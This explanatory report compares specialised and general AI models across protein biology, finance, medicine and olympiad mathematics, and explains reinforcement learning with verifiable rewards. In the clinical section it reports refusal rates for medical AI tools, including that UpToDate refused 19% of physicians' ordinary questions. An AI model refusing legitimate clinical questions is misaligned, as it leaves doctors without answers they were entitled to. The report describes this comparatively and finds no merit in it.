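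Zhang and colleagues base this view on a mistake that both kinds of system make. Cells sometimes produce shortened versions of a protein. A shortened version of human myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle, lacks two spiral segments. AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold both predicted that the rest of the chain would have almost exactly the shape it has in the complete protein, to within 0.49 and 0.81 ångströms respectively. That shape would expose a patch of water-repelling amino acids that the missing segments normally cover, so the chain would more likely unfold. The researchers found the same pattern in many of the 18 shortened proteins they examined, though they had no laboratory measurements of the real shapes. If they are right, AlphaFold 2 did not learn the physics either, despite its geometric design.

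They then tested how much of a sequence ESM-2 needs to predict a contact. They took two stretches of 11 amino acids that touch in the folded protein, hid everything else, and gradually revealed the neighbouring positions. For stretches that were close together in the chain, the model recovered half the contacts once it had about 16 neighbours on each side. Revealing positions at random was about a third as effective. In a starch-binding protein, the model predicted no contact between two segments almost 200 positions apart when it had 13 neighbours on each side, but predicted the contact fully when it had 14.

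One would expect such a sudden change if the model recognises two familiar motifs and has stored the fact that they usually touch. Zhang and colleagues could not rule out that it also stores whole folds, because a longer visible stretch might help it identify the entire protein. Their motif explanation resembles Michaud and colleagues' picture of a general model as a large collection of separate circuits.

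A rough calculation suggests that ESM-2 has enough room for these statistics. Suppose there are 20,000 protein families with an average of 256 positions each, and every position interacts with four others. Each interaction needs 20 × 20 numbers, one for each combination of amino acids. Counting each pair of positions once gives

20,000 × 256 × 4 × 400 ÷ 2 ≈ 4 billion numbers.

ESM-2's improvement begins to level off at about 3 billion parameters. The match is weak evidence, since a model may store the statistics more compactly, but it is consistent with there being a limited number of common motifs to learn.

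### Whether larger protein models still help

By 2025, larger protein language models were better at some tasks but not others. A blog post by arogozhnikov (2026) summarises evidence that Pascal Notin collected the year before on "fitness prediction", or estimating how a mutation will affect a protein's function. Across several families of models, performance levelled off after about 1 billion parameters and fell after 5 billion. The leading methods combined alignments with three-dimensional structures, and even very simple methods of this kind outperformed language models with billions of parameters.

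*Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the decline. These models score a mutation by how much less probable it is than the original amino acid. A model that gives the original a probability of 60% might give one alternative 20% and another 0.1%, which helps to separate a tolerable mutation from a damaging one. If it gives the original 99.99%, even tolerable mutations are scored as extremely unlikely. Hou and colleagues found that a moderate probability for the original sequence works best for most proteins, and that larger models tend to assign a higher one. A model can therefore get better at the task it was trained on while getting worse at a by-product skill that people want from it.

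Larger models still seem to be better at producing new proteins. *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins* (2025) introduced ProGen3, a family of models with up to 46 billion parameters, and reported that the larger ones can generate a wider range of proteins. More data can also help. *Scaling and Saturation Protein Language Models with Biological Data* (2025) compared models trained on yearly copies of a protein database from 2011 to 2024. The models' predictions of protein function were still improving, though some additions of data made them worse.

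These results suggest that adding information chosen for the task improves predictions of a mutation's effects more than enlarging the model does. They do not show that purpose-built systems are always better in biology, because a more specialised system can also use information from a protein language model, as ESMFold does with ESM-2.

### What "specific" means for a protein model

People who argue for specialised AI often cite AlphaFold as an example. Yet the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* classifies models that predict the structures of broad classes of molecules as general-purpose. Both descriptions can be reasonable, because a system trained on one kind of data or for one task can still have many uses.

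AlphaFold 2 is purpose-built in both task and field. It learned from proteins and has one main output, a structure, though biologists can use that structure to study a disease, look for a drug or interpret a blurred image from an electron microscope. ESM-2 is purpose-built only in field. Its data is also limited to proteins and its training task was only to fill in blanks, but researchers have used models in the ESM line to find contacts, estimate the effects of mutations and predict structures.

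Which of these is important depends on why someone wants a specific system. A narrow task makes accuracy easy to test, as in the CASP assessments of structure prediction, but it does not let developers foresee every use of a correct answer. Narrow training data also does not guarantee that a model lacks unwanted skills. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models because a model confined to biology could still have dangerous biological abilities.

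### Claude's search for enzymes

Language models trained on ordinary text and code now do biological research too. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) announced the first result from the company's new biology laboratory. The company had formed the group that spring to find out whether general AI models could speed up such discoveries. CRISPR, now the basis of a widely used gene-editing method, was first noticed as an unusual repeating pattern in bacterial DNA.

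Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to look for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and gave it five examples. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Claude agents wrote their own software to search DNA databases for similar genes. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that they found more than 200,000 genes for this type of enzyme and selected 20 for closer study.

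One agent noticed repeated DNA sequences beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase in viruses that infect bacteria. Other researchers had already identified the enzyme. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* explains that Anthropic claimed novelty for the repeats and an additional protein. The agents also found data from a 2022 experiment showing that infected bacteria produced large amounts of RNA from the repeats. Nobody yet knows what the system does.

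Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. He had come across the enzymes in 2022, and his group had found the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, using the same experimental data. They had not published the work, but had shared drafts and results with Claude while using it for writing and programming. Anthropic replied, according to The Irish Times, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

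Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he considers it more plausible that people at the company contributed more prior knowledge and direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that four of the six authors were senior experts in the field. Anthropic's report does not include the exact prompts, so it is hard to judge how much they narrowed the search.

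If Anthropic's account is right, the agents found the pattern independently, though Mestre's group had found it first. The case would still not show that Claude's skill in biology was an unplanned by-product of reading text. Anthropic wanted a general model, but according to its announcement, the laboratory's team also works on training Claude in biology. The finding itself was less planned, since the instructions were to find interesting examples and did not specify the repeats.

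Jonah Cool of Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company's work with research institutes differs from AlphaFold because it puts AI into scientists' daily work throughout the research process. A general model can also use specialised ones. Claude Science, Anthropic's tool for researchers, draws on more than 60 scientific databases and on open models built for particular fields.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reported that its general models could also design new proteins. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*, 40% of Claude Mythos Preview's designs for attaching to one target protein worked, compared with 3.7% of people's entries in an earlier competition. Two outside laboratories tested Claude's designs. Anthropic blocked protein design on Claude Fable 5, then its most capable model, because the same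 skill could help someone make a biological weapon, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* explains. The company planned to give vetted scientists access instead.

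## BloombergGPT and medical language models

Banks and hospitals do much of their work in ordinary language, which general-purpose models already handle. A bank or hospital that wants a "specialised" model can get one in three quite different ways. It can train a new model from scratch on text from its field, or train a general model further on that text. It can also leave a general model unchanged and build a product around it, with fixed instructions, a chosen library of documents and limits on what the model will answer.

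### BloombergGPT

Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, trained a language model from scratch. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 50 billion parameters and a training collection of about 709 billion tokens. Slightly more than half, 363 billion tokens, came from the company's archive of financial documents. Most of this archive text came from web pages on sites with financial information, and the rest included news, press releases and the accounts that companies file with regulators. The other 345 billion tokens came from public collections of general text, including Wikipedia, computer code and biomedical papers.

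Bloomberg kept the general text partly because its staff also work on legal documents and software, and partly because varied text might help the model with unfamiliar material. The archive was also too small on its own, since the scaling formulas that Wu and colleagues used called for about 1.1 trillion tokens, three times what it held. They could have added more public text, but they wanted finance to make up at least half.

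Training BloombergGPT took about 53 days on 512 graphics processors. Wu and colleagues stopped after the model had processed about 80% of the text, when the loss on held-out documents was no longer falling. *FinGPT* (2023), which describes an open alternative, puts the cost at $2.67 million.

Wu and colleagues compared BloombergGPT with three general models they could run themselves: GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters), OPT (66 billion) and BLOOM (176 billion). BloombergGPT averaged 62.5 on five public financial tests, while the others averaged between 51.9 and 54.4. It also roughly matched or beat models of similar size on general tests.

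BloombergGPT's lead was much larger on some of Bloomberg's own tests. In one, a model had to judge whether a news story would raise or lower investors' confidence in a company. This differs from ordinary sentiment, since investors may welcome news of 10,000 job cuts. BloombergGPT scored 79.6, and the general models scored between 14 and 21. Random guessing among the three labels would score higher, so the general models had probably misunderstood the labels, and the gap exaggerates how much less they knew about finance.

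Another pair of tests separates language skill from financial knowledge more clearly. BLOOM was best at finding the names of people, places and organisations in six of seven collections of text. BloombergGPT was best at giving the stock ticker of each company mentioned (such as AAPL for Apple), also in six of seven.

### GPT-4 on financial tasks

OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month that Bloomberg described its model. In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on eight sets of financial tasks. They worked at Queen's University in Canada and J.P. Morgan. They took BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper and also included small models that other researchers had trained for each task. All scores in the table run from 0 to 100. The last two rows give accuracy, and the others give F1, which counts both wrong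 labels and missed ones.

| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment towards a particular subject in news and posts | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Sentiment of tweets about a share | – | 72 | 72 |
| Classifying headlines about gold | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Identifying how two names in a company filing are related | – | 47 | 56 |
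| Single questions about financial reports | – | 78 | 69 |
| Linked questions about financial reports | 43 | 76 | 61 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks they shared. Its largest advantages were on news sentiment and on linked questions, which require calculations such as working out a company's growth from a table. Human experts still did better than GPT-4 on the questions, answering about 90% correctly. BloombergGPT was slightly better than GPT-4 at finding names, and it beat ChatGPT, OpenAI's weaker model, at classifying headlines.

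The small models did better than GPT-4 on tasks involving headlines, names and relations. In all three tasks the output has a fixed form, and the small models had learned from many labelled examples. The best model at finding names was a conditional random field, a statistical method much older than large language models. It scored 83 after training on agreements similar to those in the test but only 17 after training on general text, so its advantage depended on having such similar examples.

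These results don't show that financial text was useless to Bloomberg. GPT-4 differed from BloombergGPT in many ways besides its data, and OpenAI did not disclose its size or training text, which may have included some of the public test questions. Li and colleagues also couldn't run GPT-4 on Bloomberg's private tests, such as the one on tickers. But a company choosing a model for the public tasks would have had little reason to spend millions of dollars training its own.

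Bloomberg chose BloombergGPT's training data to make the model good at finance, and correctly predicted that it would beat the general models of the time. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether OpenAI targeted financial skill in GPT-4.

### Medical models and better prompts

In medicine, developers more often adapted a general model. Google fine-tuned its general model PaLM 2 on medical questions and answers to make Med-PaLM 2. Later in 2023, researchers at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, beat Med-PaLM 2's scores with an unmodified GPT-4. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori et al., 2023) reports that GPT-4 correctly answered just over 90% of the questions in MedQA, which are written in the style of the US medical licensing exam. It made 27% fewer errors than the best specialist system, which got about 13.5% of the questions wrong.

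Their method, Medprompt, has three parts, which *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) describes:

1. For each exam question, a program finds similar questions with known answers and puts them in the prompt as examples.
2. The examples include step-by-step reasoning that GPT-4 itself wrote, and GPT-4 reasons through the new question in the same way.
3. GPT-4 answers several times with the options in a different order, and the program takes the most common answer. This reduces the effect of any preference for, say, option B.

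None of these steps is specific to medicine, although the method needs solved medical questions. GPT-4 with good prompts did better than Med-PaLM 2, but this comparison can't show whether medical training helps, because the two systems started from different general models.

In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) tested whether additional medical training improves general language models. They compared seven medical language models with the general models they were built from, so each pair differed only in that training. With three examples in the prompt, the medical model was significantly better in 12.1% of comparisons, significantly worse in 38.2%, and tied in the rest.

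Earlier studies had been more favourable to medical models, partly because they used the same prompt for the medical model and its general counterpart. Small changes in a prompt's layout can change a model's score, and the best layout often differs between models. Suppose a medical model scores 62% with prompt A and 59% with prompt B, while its general counterpart scores 57% with A and 62% with B. A researcher who uses A for both because it suits the medical model will report a five-point gain, but there is no difference when each model gets its better prompt.

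Jeong and colleagues searched for the best prompt for each model separately, trying up to 110 combinations of layout and examples. They also counted a win only if the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. When they repeated the comparison without these precautions, using prompts with no examples, the medical models appeared to win 70.5% of the time, compared with 9.4% under the stricter method.

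The benefit was probably small partly because the general models had already been trained on much of the same material. Most of the medical models were trained on PubMed, a public archive of biomedical research that is also in common general collections. Even the general half of BloombergGPT's training text contained about 21 billion tokens of PubMed papers. By contrast, BloombergGPT's advantage in predicting text was greatest on financial filings, probably because companies usually publish them as PDF files that public collections leave out.

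Exam questions are a limited test of a medical model, so *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) added tasks based on doctors' notes and increased the number of medical models to ten. On the notes, the medical models won 26.7% of comparisons with their general-purpose counterparts and lost 56.7%. The researchers also fine-tuned both models in each comparison on the individual tasks. Medical training then raised accuracy on medical knowledge questions by only 1.6% on average and gave no consistent benefit on the notes.

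### Clinical products in 2026

Many doctors now use AI products made for medicine. One of the most popular, OpenEvidence, answers clinical questions with references to published research. Two studies in June 2026 compared it with general models and reached opposite conclusions.

A team from NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin published a study in *Nature Medicine* comparing general models with two clinical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. *Medicine*, an article by Dennstädt for the German technology site heise, reports that the general models beat both products on all three of the study's tests. On MedQA, the general models scored between 90.2% and 97.4%, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. In the most realistic test, physicians rated answers to questions that doctors had asked at work. On a scale from 1 to 4, the general models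 averaged between 3.52 and 3.62, OpenEvidence 3.24 and UpToDate 3.17. UpToDate refused to answer 19% of these questions, while the general models refused between 1% and 3%. The physicians found no significant difference in safety.

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) showed physicians two answers at a time, without naming the systems, and asked which was better. The physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answers on accuracy, usefulness, completeness, quality of sources and ease of checking. For example, they judged OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 45.0% of the time and less accurate 14.7% of the time, and the rest were ties.

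| | NYU Langone study | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Where the doctors' questions came from | A hospital's own GPT system | OpenEvidence |
| Number of doctors' questions | 100 | 620 |
| Physicians who graded the answers | 12 | 149, matched to questions by specialty |
| Method of grading | Each answer separately, from 1 to 4 | Two answers side by side |
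| Preferred systems | General models | OpenEvidence |

In each study, the doctors' questions came from people using the kind of system that won. Doctors may send a system the questions they expect it to answer well, which would favour it. This can't fully explain the results, because in both studies the same kind of system also won on questions from HealthBench, a medical test made by OpenAI. In the NYU study, OpenEvidence scored 62.6 on HealthBench and the general models scored between 77.0 and 88.0. Feng's physicians preferred OpenEvidence on HealthBench questions too, though by a smaller margin than on the doctors' questions.

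The grading method probably matters too. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that a panel of three AI models graded the NYU study's benchmark answers. When Feng and colleagues had language models repeat their physicians' work, they found that GPT-5.5 was noticeably biased towards its own answers. The physicians were also biased, tending to rate longer answers as more accurate, and GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons.

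Both studies also raise questions about conflicts of interest. OpenEvidence ran the survey for Feng and colleagues and paid the physicians, although none of the authors works for the company and the statistician did not know which system was which. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the survey. About half of the respondents had OpenEvidence accounts, but those without accounts also preferred OpenEvidence's answers. OpenEvidence accuses the NYU team of failing to disclose that the team had asked for access to the company's system to build a competing product. Eric Oermann, one of the NYU study's authors, told Spichak that the team had disclosed its relevant interests as the rules required.

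Exam scores can no longer settle whether specialized medical models are better than general ones. In September 2026 OpenEvidence tested its new model, Darwin, on 660 MedQA questions. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* reports that Darwin answered every question correctly, while Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%, or about two and six wrong answers. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that there is not enough evidence that any of these systems improves patients' health.

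### The case for small, specialised models

An organisation may still prefer a specialised model that is no more accurate, for example because it costs less to run. A transformer does about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs about a tenth of the computation of one with 70 billion. For a company that processes millions of documents a day, the saving can matter more than a few points of accuracy.

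Belcak and colleagues (2025), researchers at the chip maker Nvidia, apply this argument to AI agents, which complete a job by making many separate requests to a language model. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, they point out that most agents send every request to one large general model, even though many requests are fairly simple. An agent that pays invoices, for instance, might ask a model to find the total, choose an expense category and fill in a form. The researchers argue that small models should do most of this work, and they outline a way to move existing agents over to them. Theirs is a position paper rather than an experiment. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, similarly recommends using small models by default and large ones for the hardest cases, such as long chains of reasoning or judgements that affect safety.

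This is an argument for small models, which need not be limited to one field. A small general model could also fill in the form, although fine-tuning it on past invoices may make it more reliable. Similarly, a hospital that doesn't want to send patients' records to another company can run an open-weight model on its own computers, and a general model protects the records as well as a medical one.

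Private data is a better reason to specialise. General models have not been trained on a hospital's internal records or much of Bloomberg's archive. According to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, the NYU researchers themselves suggest that hospitals develop models using their own data and use general ones for less sensitive work. However, an organisation can also supply private documents in the prompt, and updating those is easier than retraining a model, which matters in finance. BloombergGPT's financial training data ended in July 2022, and *FinGPT* points out that retraining such a model is expensive.

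Easier validation is a common argument for purpose-built systems, but it applies only when the task is narrow, such as classifying headlines. A chatbot that answers any medical question covers only one field, but its answers are open-ended and experts judge them differently. When two of Feng's physicians compared the same answers, they agreed on which was easier to verify only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

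### Which kind of specialisation works

The evidence gives little support for training a large model from scratch for work in ordinary language. BloombergGPT lost its advantage on most public tests within months, and training it had also required a great deal of general text. The approach makes more sense when the data is unlike ordinary text and general models were trained on little of it, as with the protein sequences used to train ESM-2.

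Adapting a general model works best for a narrow task with many labelled examples. Several of the small models in Li's comparison were adapted this way, including the one that beat GPT-4 at classifying headlines. Those results date from 2023, so a company should repeat the comparison with a current general model before relying on them. Further training on a whole field has a weaker record, at least in medicine. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) notes that there is still no conclusive evidence that medical models consistently beat general ones in everyday practice.

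Building a product around an unchanged general model is often the easiest option to try, since it requires no training. Doctorina, which questions patients about their symptoms, is one example. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists its components as several OpenAI models with separate roles, such as interviewing the patient, translating and writing the final recommendation.

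The June 2026 studies are harder to interpret as evidence about this approach, because OpenEvidence and UpToDate do not publish which models they started from or how they trained them. Feng and colleagues credit OpenEvidence's results to engineering and customisation for its users. OpenEvidence's largest lead was in the quality of its sources, which a company can improve by choosing what the system searches, without changing the model. Choosing sources suits some questions better than others. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose but takes a difficult case to a general model.

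## Olympiad mathematics: from purpose-built provers to general models

Specialised and general models are easier to compare in mathematics than in finance or medicine, where experts often disagree about which answer is better. A program can check many mathematical answers, and sometimes whole proofs. Systems built to prove theorems had the best AI result at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in 2024, and general-purpose models overtook them a year later.

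The IMO is an annual contest for school students. It has six problems worth seven points each, and contestants work on them in two sessions of four and a half hours. They have to write complete proofs, so a correct final answer is not enough.

### AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes the two systems that the company tried on that year's problems. One of them, AlphaProof, works in Lean, a formal language that lets a program check every step of a proof. People have written relatively few Lean proofs for a model to learn from, so DeepMind fine-tuned one of Google's Gemini models to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into formal statements. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove each statement. DeepMind trained AlphaProof's language model on each proof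 or disproof that Lean accepted, which helped it with harder problems. The learning algorithm was AlphaZero, which DeepMind had earlier used for chess and Go.

AlphaProof continued training during the contest. It generated variations of a problem, proved the ones it could, and learned from those proofs until it could solve the original.

AlphaGeometry 2 combines a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that uses fixed rules to derive new facts about a figure from known ones. The engine sometimes needs an extra point or line before it can finish a proof, and the language model suggests one. A 2024 problem asked for a proof that two angles add up to 180°. AlphaGeometry 2 added a point that created several pairs of similar triangles and found a proof 19 seconds after receiving the formal version of the problem.

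Together the systems solved four problems perfectly and scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point below the gold threshold. Of the 609 human contestants, 58 reached that threshold. AlphaProof solved the year's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging.

The systems worked under easier conditions than the students. People first translated the problems into formal language for them, and they solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others.

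Both systems were purpose-built, and Lean gave AlphaProof the kind of specification that Stoica and colleagues call for. But AlphaProof still depended on general training, because its language model had been through ordinary pretraining and its supply of problems came from Gemini, a general-purpose model.

### Gold medals and perfect scores

For the 2025 olympiad, Google used a version of Gemini with Deep Think, a mode in which the model explores several possible solutions at once and combines them. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that the model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points. It read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit. The contest's coordinators graded its answers.

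OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental language model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), the model worked under the same time limits without the internet or other tools. Former IMO medallists graded the proofs for OpenAI, so this result was less official than Google's.

In July 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (also known as RedNote), announced that their AI systems had achieved perfect scores of 42 out of 42. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* reports that only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well. After the students had finished, companies received the problems and had to submit answers within a time limit. An investor, Deedy Das, then gave the problems to four other models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported full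 marks for all four.

Xiaohongshu, a company best known for its social media app, built dots-note-3.0, the first AI model to achieve a perfect score at the maths Olympiad. Chen (2026) notes in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that it was the lightest of a family of three models. Two years after DeepMind's specialised systems had needed days, a perfect score no longer required a leading AI company's largest model.

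### The Navier–Stokes problem

The people who set an olympiad problem already know a solution, but in September 2026 an OpenAI system answered a question that had been open for about 90 years. The question was whether, according to the Navier–Stokes equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions could reach unlimited speed in a finite time. These equations apply Newton's second law to moving fluids, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. The Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000.

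OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth force can form a vortex that shrinks and speeds up without limit, while the fluid's total energy stays finite.

The system consisted of AI agents running on an unreleased model. A group of about 10,000 agents working at the same time found the proof roughly 88 hours after the first agents started. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

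OpenAI's researchers steered this effort a good deal. They told some groups of agents to look for a proof that fluids stay smooth and others to look for a counterexample. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the researchers moved agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

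The proof also drew heavily on earlier mathematics. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had found how to combine an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions into one that breaks down, but their method needed a force that was not smooth. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used AI models to overcome this difficulty for fluids without viscosity. OpenAI began its own attempt after hearing rumours of their work. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI might have benefited from the pair's work with its models. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen that work, though it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its models had helped to improve them.

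Other open problems needed far less computation. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that finding ten such results cost roughly $2,000 in total. By late October the company had also released solutions to, or partial progress on, 372 major problems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*.

### Rewards for correct answers

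Larger models and better data account for some of the progress in mathematics since GPT-3, but Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models suggests that later training also contributed. The main method in that training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually detailed account of this method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers started with a model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. They gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic, but no worked solutions to imitate, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A program compared the model's final answers to mathematics problems with the correct ones, and ran its code for programming problems on a set of tests. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in separate marked sections.

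Each round of training works as follows:

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question.
2. The program scores each answer.
3. Training raises the probability of the answers that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest.

The size of each adjustment depends on a number called the advantage:

advantage = (score of this answer − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

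Suppose the model writes only four answers and one is correct, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer has one of −0.25 ÷ 0.43, or about −0.58. The table gives the advantages for other groups of four.

| Correct answers out of four | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
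|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

A correct answer counts most when it is rare. If every answer is right or every answer is wrong, the model learns nothing from that question, because no answer scores better than the others. Two further terms in the formula keep the model from changing too fast, one by capping the effect of any single update and the other by penalising the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself.

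DeepSeek trained the model for 10,400 steps. In each step, the model answered 32 questions 16 times each, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the model answered each AIME question 16 times and the researchers took the most common answer, accuracy reached 86.7%.

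### Checking that nobody had scripted

The model's answers also grew longer. DeepSeek told the model to reason before answering but did not tell it how. As training went on, the model increasingly revisited earlier steps and tried other approaches. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its reasoning. In one example DeepSeek published, the model stops after several lines of algebra on an equation with nested square roots and starts again from the original equation.

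Rewarding accuracy would make checking more common even though no one asked for it. Suppose a model's first attempt is wrong 30% of the time, and checking repairs half of these errors, raising accuracy from 70% to 85%. Answers that include a check then score above the group's average more often, so training makes them more likely. DeepSeek targeted mathematical accuracy through its choice of problems and reward, and checking was a by-product.

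The researchers caused one of the sudden jumps in the training curve. After about 8,200 steps, they doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length rose sharply. Someone who saw only the graph might mistake this for a new ability.

### Creating an ability or drawing it out

If a model never answers a question correctly, this kind of training has no correct answer to reinforce. If the model has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, a group of 16 answers will include a correct one about 15% of the time. If the chance is one in 10,000, that falls to 0.16%. The method therefore depends on what the model can already do after pretraining, and researchers disagree about whether the method adds anything new.

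Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that it mostly does not. They compared base models, which had not had this training, with the versions that had, and allowed each model many attempts at a problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on each attempt is p and the attempts are independent, then

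pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 1% and k = 256, this gives 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. A base model that nearly always fails on a single attempt will therefore usually solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts.

Yue and colleagues found that, across several families of models, the base models already contained the solution paths that the trained models used. Training made those paths more likely, which raised the score on a single attempt. But the trained models could not find a correct path for some problems that the base models could solve. A made-up example with two problems shows how both results can occur.

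| | Chance of solving problem A | Chance of solving problem B | Average score, one attempt | Average score, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much better for someone who asks once, yet it can solve fewer problems.

Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning draws out abilities the base model already has. Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that base models sometimes check their own work before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek accepts much of this view. Its pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including written-out reasoning, and some web pages in it contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says this exposure let the base model produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then pick out and improve.

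One reply to Yue's argument is that pass@k can count a problem as solved when the base model only guessed the answer. If a problem has 1,000 possible answers, a model that guesses at random has about a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts. Wen and colleagues counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct, and by this measure the trained models kept their lead even with many attempts. That weakens Yue's argument about exams with short numerical answers. It applies less to programming problems, where code is unlikely to pass a good set of tests by luck.

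Another reply is that the training had been too short. Researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. They reported that it solved some problems that its base model failed to solve no matter how many attempts it was given.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses many attempts per problem to find the limit of what a base model can solve. It then provides a teacher's guidance on examples near or beyond that limit, and uses reinforcement learning to make the new reasoning reliable. This raised scores on both a single attempt and 256 attempts for base models from three families. The combined method extended what the models could do, but the new reasoning came from the teacher, so the experiment does not show that rewards alone would have produced it.

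The difference between creating an ability and drawing it out also becomes less clear for long problems. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and a base model gets each one right 63% of the time, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem about 1% of the time. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 98%, it solves the problem about 82% of the time, and one could fairly say that the ability was there all along. With 30 steps, the same training raises the success rate from about one in a million to about 55%. The model can then solve problems that nobody would have seen it solve before, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

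The evidence so far supports Yue and colleagues' account of much ordinary training, but it does not show that the method is limited in this way in general. All these experiments used models far weaker than the one that worked on Navier–Stokes.

### Does mathematical training help with other work?

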